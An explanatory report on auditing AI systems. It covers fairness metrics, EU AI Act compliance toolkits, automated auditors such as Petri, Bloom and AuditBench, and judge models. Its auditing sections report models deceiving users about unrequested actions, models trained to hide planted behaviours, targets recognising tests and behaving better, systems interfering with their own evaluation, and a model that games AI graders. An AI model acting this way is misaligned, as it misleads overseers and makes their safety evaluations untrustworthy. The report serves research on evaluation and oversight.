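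The same conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its critics showed that it overestimated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which violates the balance conditions. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true, and the two sides disagreed about which measure mattered.

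Some fairness measures are compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that a calibrated tool can also rank people equally well in each group, meaning that in each group it is equally likely to score a random qualified person above a random unqualified one. The paper rejects "separation", a stricter form of the balance conditions, as unsuitable for judging risk scores. An auditor who agrees can avoid the conflict between calibration and balance, but only by deciding that balance matters less.

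Somebody has to choose which measure to use by weighing qualified applicants' interest in an equal chance against the interest of recruiters, and of the people who pass, in having a pass mean the same for everyone. More automation would not settle this, since software can calculate every measure almost instantly and more test data would only make the figures more certain. An auditor who wanted software to pick the rule that does the least total harm would first have to say how bad a wrong rejection is compared with a wrong pass, which is much the same choice.

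Better technology can make the choice less important, though. If a tool passed 95% of qualified applicants and only 1% of unqualified ones, 99% of the people it passed in group A would be qualified, compared with 96% in group B, and few people would object much to a gap that small. But a screening tool may never be that accurate, because it's hard to tell from an application how well someone will do a job.

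Mökander and colleagues accept that tensions between principles have no fixed solution. They write that an audit should help reach resolutions that are "at least publicly defensible" rather than try to codify ethics. For the screening tool, that would mean publishing both sets of figures and the reasons for preferring one.

### Who sets the measure and the threshold

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) says general criteria are hard to set because the Act covers such a wide range of technologies and uses. CERRE proposes a general principle for working out the right level of accuracy, with more specific requirements where needed. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), which turns the Act into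 tests for language models, adds that legal texts deliberately leave room for judges to use their discretion.

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues object that the Act tells developers to avoid unfair bias without naming a fairness measure. They argue that the resulting legal risk would deter investment. They want the user of a tool to choose a measure that suits the application, and companies to post their scores on a public dashboard that shows whether an auditor has checked them.

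This would make the choice visible, but a company could still select a measure that its tool meets. The dashboard should therefore show measures that conflict. The four that Teodorescu and colleagues propose include demographic parity, which the screening tool fails, and two that compare error rates, which it meets. None of the four would show that when the tool passes someone, it is right 89% of the time in one group and 67% in the other.

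The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lets each organisation set its own thresholds for applications built on large language models (LLMs). It rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis app needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

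One of its case studies describes Litmus, a testing tool from Singapore's government technology agency. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses to prompts that try to provoke unsafe ones, because most users are unlikely to attempt sophisticated attacks and no application can resist every creative one. But when advice could seriously harm or mislead citizens, a single failure calls for investigation, whatever the overall score. Both rules are judgements about which failures the public can tolerate. Once people have set the 95% threshold, software can apply it to every new version of a chatbot.

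### What existing toolkits test automatically

AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022 and made open source in 2023, separates technical tests from "process checks", in which people answer questions about how their organisation works. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles and 106 process checks. Each check describes a process and the evidence that would show it took place. Under transparency, for example, a company should design a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is a document containing the policy. A 2025 update extended the framework to generative AI.

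The software has technical tests for only three of the principles, fairness, explainability and robustness, and only for "traditional" models, such as those that classify or predict, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*. The remaining eight principles, which account for 89 of the 106 process checks, have no technical test. Users first design the report they want, which determines the tests and checks they have to complete, according to the foundation's *How It Works*. For companies that want to follow the framework, ready-made templates set which tests and checks apply.

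COMPL-AI starts instead from the text of the EU AI Act. Guldimann and colleagues took six principles from the Act, derived technical requirements for language models from its articles, and matched as many requirements as they could to existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They found no technical requirement under human agency and oversight, because that principle concerns society and the whole system in which a model operates. They found no usable benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Even this software relies partly on forms, in which the developer enters details such as the energy used in training.

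In March 2026, the code page for *COMPL-AI*, a project by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, listed 27 benchmarks, and its developers were revising the set to cover more of the Act. Nine benchmarks measure general capabilities such as mathematics and programming. Another three, under the heading "societal alignment", test qualities such as truthfulness. The table matches the other 15 to the nearest AI Verify principle.

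| Principle in AI Verify | Process checks | Technical tests in its toolkit | Nearest COMPL-AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 | No | 1, on harmful content |
| Transparency | 15 | No | 1, on admitting to being an AI |
| Security | 14 | No | 2 |
| Accountability | 14 | No | 0 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No | 0 |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes | 5 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes | 4 |
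| Inclusive growth and well-being | 6 | No | 0 |
| Data governance | 4 | No | 0 |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes | 2, on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |

Automatic tests tend to cover principles about a model's output rather than principles about the organisation around it, such as human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the AI Act's aim for oversight, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A process check can confirm that somebody has the job of overseeing a system, but to find out whether that person reduces the risk, an auditor has to test them, for instance with planted harmful replies. Software could run such a test, but only on a real reviewer under normal working conditions.

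COMPL-AI has four benchmarks for fairness, while IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias in decisions because it holds that every use has its own definition of fairness. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation and IMDA's guidance concerns finished applications. One COMPL-AI benchmark measures whether a model's judgements about people's income depend on their sex. A bad score would be a warning to anyone building a hiring tool on that model, but a good score wouldn't show that the finished tool treats qualified women fairly.

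For finished applications, IMDA suggests two kinds of bias test that a company can adapt. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups, as in the screening example. Perturbation testing changes one attribute of an applicant, such as their sex, and checks whether the decision changes. If the screening tool never uses an applicant's group, it could show no bias in any perturbation test, but its passes would still be less reliable for group B.

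Research on evaluation methods shows a similar split. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, reviewed 34 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and sorted the methods into four classes:

- **Conceptual** methods are frameworks that nobody has yet tested or worked out in detail. They were the most common.
- **Manual** methods are mostly questionnaires, such as the European Commission's ALTAI. They can cover many principles but take a lot of time.
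- **Semi-automated** methods have software calculate the measures while a person sets thresholds or decides between conflicting ones.
- **Automated** methods score a system without a person. They are consistent, but they depend on predefined measures, which many aspects of trustworthy AI lack.

The review describes automated methods for fairness, trust and safety, but only conceptual and manual ones for transparency. McCormack and Bendechache prefer semi-automated evaluation, and note that even for fairness, which has the most mature tools, a person still has to decide what is fair in each use. In one study the review cites, researchers used two popular fairness toolkits to reduce age bias in job selection and judged them impractical because they required so much human effort.

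Having many tests does not guarantee that they cover the relevant risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risk categories in EU rules for general-purpose models and found a serious mismatch. Developers had not designed the benchmarks to measure the large-scale risks that the rules address.

### Could models choose the criteria?

Models might be able to take over these choices as well. A language model can draft a list of fairness requirements for a hiring tool in seconds, and it could in principle interview far more people about their values than a committee could. Researchers have tried more modest approaches. McCormack and Bendechache describe one proposal to extract rules from policy documents and another to extract ethical norms from social media, with people reviewing the result. They class both as conceptual, so neither is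 evidence that the approach works. Norms from social media would also overrepresent people who post a lot.

According to the same review, AI and legal experts often disagree with laypeople about what is fair, and views vary between cultures. Even with a perfect survey of these views, somebody would have to decide whether the majority prevails and whether applicants' views should count for more than employers'. A government could let a model make those decisions too, but under UNESCO's principles the government would remain responsible for delegating them.

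The case for using models is stronger when they apply criteria that people have already chosen. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports growing interest in using language models to assess whether systems comply with AI regulation. It also notes that researchers had no standard way to measure how well models do this, and it provides an open dataset meant to fill that gap. IMDA suggests that developers use software to generate test questions and expected answers from an application's own documents. Companies in a Singapore pilot still found human experts critical at every stage of testing, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The companies' requests included industry standards on "what to test".

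Models could also help people choose a measure. For the screening tool, a model could propose a dozen measures, calculate how each would change the results, and find the applicants whose treatment depends on which one the company adopts. A hiring manager would probably decide better after reading ten of those applications than after reading only the definitions.

### How a measure can miss the value it stands for

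A system can score well on a measure without having the quality that the measure represents. In IMDA's example, a summary is tested on whether the source supports every statement in it and whether it includes all the important information. A word-for-word copy of the source would get full marks on both, so IMDA adds a third measure that compares the length of the summary with that of the source.

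A test may also be too weak to find the problem. When Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models in 2024, every one received a perfect score for protecting personal data because the available tests could not detect memorised data in any of them, though the models may have memorised some. This score affected the overall results, which averaged five principles with equal weight. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 overall, but would have averaged 0.80 without its 1.00 for privacy and data governance, which combines the personal data test with a similar one for copyrighted text. Guldimann and colleagues justified their choice of equal weights by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements.

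In other cases the measure covers only part of the requirement. The AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. COMPL-AI tested this with 74 yes-or-no questions that a model should answer by saying it is not human. A model could answer all 74 correctly and still never tell users who don't ask that it is an AI. AI Verify's process checks have a similar weakness, since a document can prove that a company has a communication policy without showing that anyone follows it.

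Some ways of improving a score make matters worse. The screening company could make passes equally reliable in both groups by letting the tool wrongly pass 20 of group A's 50 unqualified applicants instead of 5. Then 40 of the 60 applicants passed in group A would be qualified, or 67%, the same as in group B. The measure would show equality, but nobody in group B would be better off and the recruiter would have 15 more unqualified people to interview.

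Using several measures makes such failures easier to notice, particularly if a person also reads the output. The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, first measured how much wording its summaries shared with reference summaries. This measure penalises correct paraphrases, so they also checked whether the judgment supported the meaning of each sentence. Human evaluators then read summaries to catch subtle errors that both automated measures might have missed. According to IMDA, the evaluations led the developers to highlight paragraphs with weak support in the source, so that users know which ones to check.

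## Running tests automatically: how AI models audit other models

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model. An auditor model can instead make up a situation, respond to what the target system does and then try a different approach. The idea goes back at least to 2022, when *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al.) described using one language model to write hostile prompts for another. Newer tools add long conversations, simulated software and a judge model that scores the result. Anthropic's Petri and Bloom are useful examples because their code and documentation are public.

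### One audit from start to finish

A Petri audit begins with a short instruction, called a seed, that a person usually writes. In the running example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a four-sentence seed instructs the auditor model to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and does not realise it, and to see whether the target model will support the user's irrational or destructive plans.

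The auditor model writes everything else. It drafts a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation). If the scenario needs tools, such as an email account, the auditor defines them and makes up their outputs, so no real code runs. It then sends the first message, which in the example comes from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings tonight, drive to Nevada and start a new life.

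The target replies, the auditor reads the reply and writes the next message, and this continues for up to 30 turns by default. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. For example, if the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust before acting, the auditor can go back, leave out the mention of savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor has a record of the first attempt, so it can compare the two replies and see whether the target's caution depended on that one alarming detail.

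When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches. It gives a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension in a list and cites numbered messages as evidence. In Meridian Labs' sample result, the target scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because it helped once the auditor had softened the request, "despite flags in the original user message". A reader might dispute this score if the auditor had replaced the original message, because the target could no longer see those flags and the softened request, for help planning a road trip, was harmless. Someone has to read the transcript to check whether the message was replaced.

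Petri stores the transcripts and scores in a log, where people can sort the transcripts by their score on any dimension. Some dimensions describe the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario or got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these scores first and, if they look bad, to verify the transcript by hand, since scores from a failed audit "reflect noise, not behavior". According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the most common cause of a disappointing audit is a weak auditor model.

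People also choose the models and dimensions and revise the seeds. When Anthropic released Petri, it wrote that researchers could test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort", which describes running a test better than designing one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the developers spend most of their time brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. They then draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite any seed that misled the auditor.

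### What Petri and Bloom have found

The first published Petri run covered 14 models and 111 seeds, according to *Petri*, the post that introduced the tool. The current version has 38 dimensions and more than 170 seeds. A full run typically takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model fees, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

For the January 2026 release, Anthropic ran each target through 181 seeds twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judge models, each from a different company, scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the simulated user asked.

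These scores can rank models, but they do not show how often users will encounter a problem. Anthropic explains that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If the developers doubled the number of seeds that could provoke deception, the average deception score would probably rise even if the model did not change.

Anthropic also runs a larger private audit on its own models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 reported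 a slight worsening of overall misaligned behaviour. A company publishing a decline on its own test is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot tell what the private scenarios leave out.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tests a single behaviour in four stages. A model first works out what a description of the behaviour means, then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. In the third stage, a model acts out each scenario with the target, and in the fourth, a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Bloom now runs on top of Petri and uses its auditor, target and judge (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

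Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including encouraging users' delusions and resisting shutdown. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Designing, refining and generating these tests took them a few days. But they do not recommend Bloom for checking whether code works or a proof is correct. And because a model simulates the users and tools, Bloom cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

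### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model deceives people, so researchers can't check an audit against a correct answer. Instead, they plant a flaw and check whether the audit finds it. Gupta and colleagues wrote system prompts that gave models ten quirks, such as flattery, and ran Bloom on each model with and without its quirk. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model already showed about as often as the modified one. This was a fairly easy test, because Bloom had a description of the quirk to look for.

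An auditor usually has no such description. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 56 models with hidden behaviours. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again by two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

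An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives the average success rate for some of these sets.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
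|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes varied first words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

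Success varied widely around these averages. The agent usually found behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery, without any extra tool. In one group of models, it identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but two of the helper models raised this to 15 of 16. Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

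Petri's summaries made the agent slightly worse overall because it relied on them too much. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas taken from Petri. The summaries did help the agent identify a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its default seeds, which mostly offered opportunities for serious sabotage, though a user with a particular worry could write better ones.

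Repeating an audit raises the chance of finding a behaviour, but it also produces more guesses to check. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the behaviour, the chance that at least one of 16 independent runs finds it is 1 − (15/16)^16, or about 64%. But the 16 runs also produce 160 guesses, most of them wrong. In AuditBench, a model that had been given the answer sorted them. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate each plausible guess.

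AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a model was clean. Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models in November and found that only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. Its own detection method worked on all seven. The screening compared the models with Qwen 3 14B, the smaller of AuditBench's two base models. The figures in the table come from the larger one, so the problem may not affect them.

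The investigator was also a small model by late 2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better, so automated auditing can probably do better than 58%. It is harder to say how a better auditor would do against a better target. A planted flaw comes from a narrow, recent stage of training, while one that developed by itself might be more spread out and harder to find.

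### When the target recognises a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would lead an audit to overestimate its safety. In Petri, clues include implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave). Anthropic tried to address this in Petri 2.0 by rewriting the seeds by hand, adding concrete background so that the auditor had less to invent. It also had another model check each of the auditor's steps and send back anything unrealistic.

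On Claude models, using the checking model and the rewritten seeds together cut the rate at which targets voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the checking model alone and 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone. After a 47.3% cut, a model that had voiced suspicion in 40 of 100 conversations would still do so in about 21.

More realistic tests can also be harder to interpret. To make honeypots less obvious, the developers placed them later in the conversation, among mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably just missed the honeypot. They could not have distinguished this from a real improvement using the scores alone.

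Petri 3 has an add-on called Dish that, according to Anthropic, can run a test with the model's real system prompt and inside the software that surrounds the model in actual use. This should remove many clues that it is a test, but a scenario can still look suspicious if the events in it are unlikely. For example, a chatbot rarely comes across evidence of a massive fraud.

It is also difficult to measure how often models recognize tests, because researchers mostly count the cases where a model mentions one. Anthropic expects that its remedies also reduce unspoken recognition but has no concrete evidence of how much. Even measurements of spoken recognition can conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found this model voicing more suspicion than its recent predecessors, while Petri's data suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri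 was wrong, and it may well have been, but people had to decide which measurement to believe.

Tested systems have also interfered with their own evaluation, according to Greenblatt's (2026) report from METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Who the target thinks it is talking to

A target can also change its behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in *User awareness in frontier models*. They ran Claude models inside Claude Code, a programming tool that can give the model the user's email address, and varied the user's identity among 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general US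 population. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. For example, the model had to say how it would act in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would really do so.

The average effects were small. The model's answers to famous people in AI were 1.4 percentage points less confident on the dilemmas than its answers to the general population, and its grades were 0.11 points lower (out of 10) when they asked it to mark a reply. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name can have some effect by itself. The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often.

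Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The models' written reasoning rarely explained the difference. The user's identity came up in under 1% of trials in the main experiment, and in under 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models in the wider comparison. It came up much more often in earlier models' reasoning, including 30% of trials for Claude Opus 4.5.

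Shifts of a point or two would hardly change a ranking of models, but the implication is more worrying for behaviour that appears only with particular people. Auditor models usually invent names and companies, so Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on a real and important identity. Rewriting a seed to include a specific name makes it more realistic, but doesn't solve this problem if the name is made up.

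One behaviour planted in AuditBench's models is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped. Getting the model to write users' messages worked. The model wrote messages in which users said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated staff of different companies. This method succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession.

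Auditors can also examine real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objected that random samples of real conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right about the weakness of the other method, so it makes sense to use both. Auditors can simulate a dangerous situation before any user encounters it, and sample real conversations to check whether the model behaves as it did in the simulation.

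### What the auditor model does not think of

An audit can cover only the situations that its authors, human or machine, come up with. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's audits, points out that the evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model they were testing, so they may share its blind spots, and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

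Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview favoured itself by auditing it with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found no sign that it did. But both auditors were Claude models, so the comparison would not have revealed a blind spot they shared. Petri 2.0 guards against this better by using auditors from two companies. The choice of auditor can affect what an audit finds. When Gupta and colleagues had different models act out the same Bloom scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one planted quirk, a tendency to become ever more peppy. The quirky and normal models differed by about 1 point with GPT-5 as the auditor and by about 6 points with the others.

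Safety training can make a model a worse auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that when existing auditor models have to play malicious users who want to cause a catastrophe, they either refuse or fail to get the target to do harmful work. The audit then makes the target look safer than it is.

Automated auditors can also miss failures because they lack local knowledge. Park and colleagues studied shopping assistants, where a reply can count as a failure depending on the product's condition, its price, or the marketplace's own rules. If an assistant invents a specification, a customer may buy the product because of it. A general-purpose auditor may not detect that a reply breaks a marketplace rule, and might never test a question about a used car seat. Park and colleagues also cite research showing that ordinary users find failures that experts overlook, because some arise only in particular kinds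 of use.

A model's habits shape the tests it writes, and this effect can be measured in political questions. Gupta and colleagues had different models write 100 political questions each. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The result of an audit for political bias could therefore depend on which model wrote the questions. The same may well happen with questions about religion or family life in countries that the training data covers thinly, and an auditor model would have no obvious way to detect it.

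Large sets of tests can also be repetitive. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains only ten distinct scenarios, each in five versions. If the tests were independent, passing all 50 would rule out a failure rate above about 6% at 95% confidence. If the five versions of a scenario always gave the same result, the audit would contain only ten independent tests, and the limit would be about 26%. The actual limit is somewhere between the two. Gupta and colleagues found that repetition made little difference for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out a behaviour, but that results varied a lot for those in the middle.

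This may also explain why the three helper models did so well in AuditBench. Each generated varied inputs for a technique that the investigator could already use by itself. Without a helper, the techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue a text, it never did.

### Whether volume makes automation necessary

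Bloom's comparison of 16 models supports the premise that there is too much AI behaviour to check by hand. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need 3,200 hours to read its 19,200 conversations, which is most of two working years. But a Petri run on one model is much smaller, and someone could read all 362 transcripts at the same speed in about 60 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a company about to release a model to millions of people. People could not easily hold those conversations themselves, because they would have to play every user and tool for up to 30 turns and start again whenever the target resisted. The premise is therefore stronger for running tests than for reading the transcripts, at least until an audit covers many models or versions.

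Whether AI models can audit other models well enough depends on what the audit is for. They are already good at writing tests and at finding behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation. Even a mediocre auditor is useful for the failures it flags, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose one model in five has a hidden flaw of the kind in AuditBench, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 35.5% of flaws, a model with a clean result still has a (0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8), or about 14%, chance of being flawed. If it finds 58%, as the best tool did, the chance is just under 10%. Both are lower than the original 20%, but few people would release a medical chatbot on that evidence alone. To bring the risk down to 1%, the audit would have to find about 96% of such flaws, which the AuditBench agent did only for the behaviours that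 were easiest to see.

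## Judging the results: where models and people agree, and where each goes wrong

Judge models now do much of the work of deciding which test transcripts show a failure. Their accuracy is hard to check because the usual standard is a human verdict, and people make mistakes too.

### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model reads the material together with a rubric, a set of instructions on what to reward and penalise. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reproduces a prompt that gives the judge a task, a reply, a rubric and a reference answer that would earn full marks. The judge must write feedback before giving a score from 1 to 5. The feedback helps a person understand the score, though the judge's stated reasons may differ from what produced it. Other prompts have the judge choose the better of two replies. The judge then doesn't have to distinguish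 a 3 from a 4, but the better reply may still be unacceptable.

The same reply can score well under one rubric and badly under another. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the helpfulness of two replies with a prompt that favours the one answering more of the request and gives no credit for refusing. A safety prompt in the 2024 study defines an unsafe reply as one that contains unacceptable language such as profanity, or targeted offence. Suppose a user asks how to poison someone, and one assistant refuses while another gives polite, accurate instructions. The helpfulness judge should pick the instructions, and the safety judge, if it applied its definition literally, would have no reason to mark them unsafe. Both judges would be following their prompts, but an auditor looking for dangerous advice could not use either score.

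The tone of a prompt also affects a model's judgments. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish sound research proposals from weak ones, using experts' verdicts as the reference. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. An auditor could therefore make the same model look very lenient or fairly strict by changing the prompt's tone.

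### Biases in judge models

Order is the easiest bias to measure, because an auditor only has to swap two items and ask again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Swapping the proposals changed the models' stated probability that a given one was better by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a judge might give proposal A a 60% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 47.5%, which removes the advantage of coming first but leaves almost no preference between the proposals. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to do worse on the benchmark, even after averaging.

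Judges can also give too much weight to the wrong part of the material. Each proposal in TASTE answered a question, and under the rubric judges were not supposed to focus on how well it did so, but the models did. When two proposals answered the same question, the question drove 42% of the models' verdicts, based on their written justifications. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

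Judge models are also suspected of favoring long replies and the style of their own model family. The helpfulness prompt in *Who Pays More for Safety?* tries to prevent the first bias by asking for concise answers and telling the judge to ignore writing style. These instructions may not work, and an auditor can check by padding a reply with sentences that add nothing and scoring it again. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) compared 11 judge models with human annotators on 576 safety prompts and tested whether superficial features of a reply affected the verdicts. Its subtitle gives the conclusion, that such judges "are not robust to artifacts". The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

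*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides some more recent evidence on family preference. The study used models to translate mathematics into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and other models to judge the translations. GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements when they were written by GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, and the same share when they were written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since equal scores could hide a bias if Claude's translations were better.

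A target model may also learn to please judges. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's newest model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, judges will overrate such a model, and the problem will be hard to detect from scores alone.

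Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges each missed 10% of failures independently, only 1% would get past both. But Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both to agree removed only 17. They warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models' errors are correlated. An auditor who requires every judge to pass an output will let fewer failures through than one who uses a majority vote, but will also reject more good outputs.

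### How judges compare with people

*AIReg-Bench* compares models with people trained in law. Its 120 excerpts of technical documentation describe invented high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. A language model wrote the excerpts, following instructions on whether and how each system should breach a particular article of the EU AI Act. Six people (lawyers, law graduates and law students) scored the excerpts, with three rating each one from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

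Of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624, mostly because it was too lenient. It scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its bias but made its scores less accurate in other respects.

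The experts agreed less well among themselves, at 0.651 on a similar scale. This doesn't show that Gemini is better at legal assessment than they are, because the median of three people smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than any one of them. The excerpts were probably easier to assess than a real case, since a company that breaks the law may not describe the breach in its own documentation. Human assessors can also examine source code and interview staff. Still, these were models from 2025, and an assessment can cost €7,500, so a model that reads the documentation first could already save a lot of expert time.

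Zhang and colleagues studied the narrower question of how to check automatically whether a statement translated into Lean has the same meaning as the textbook's version. Lean itself can verify only that the translation is well formed. Their criterion accepts a translation if it compiles in Lean and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On 59 translations of randomly chosen statements, the criterion matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times, compared with 45 for LeanScorer, an earlier automatic method.

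The criterion's rejections were wrong more often than its acceptances. Reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted, but they also accepted 16 of 74 translations that had compiled and been rejected by the judges (3 of 7 in the first sample and 13 of 67 in a second). In an audit, wrongly rejecting a good output is usually safer than accepting a bad one, provided that a person reads the rejected outputs. That person can catch the mistake in a few minutes, whereas no one may ever notice a bad output that the judge accepted.

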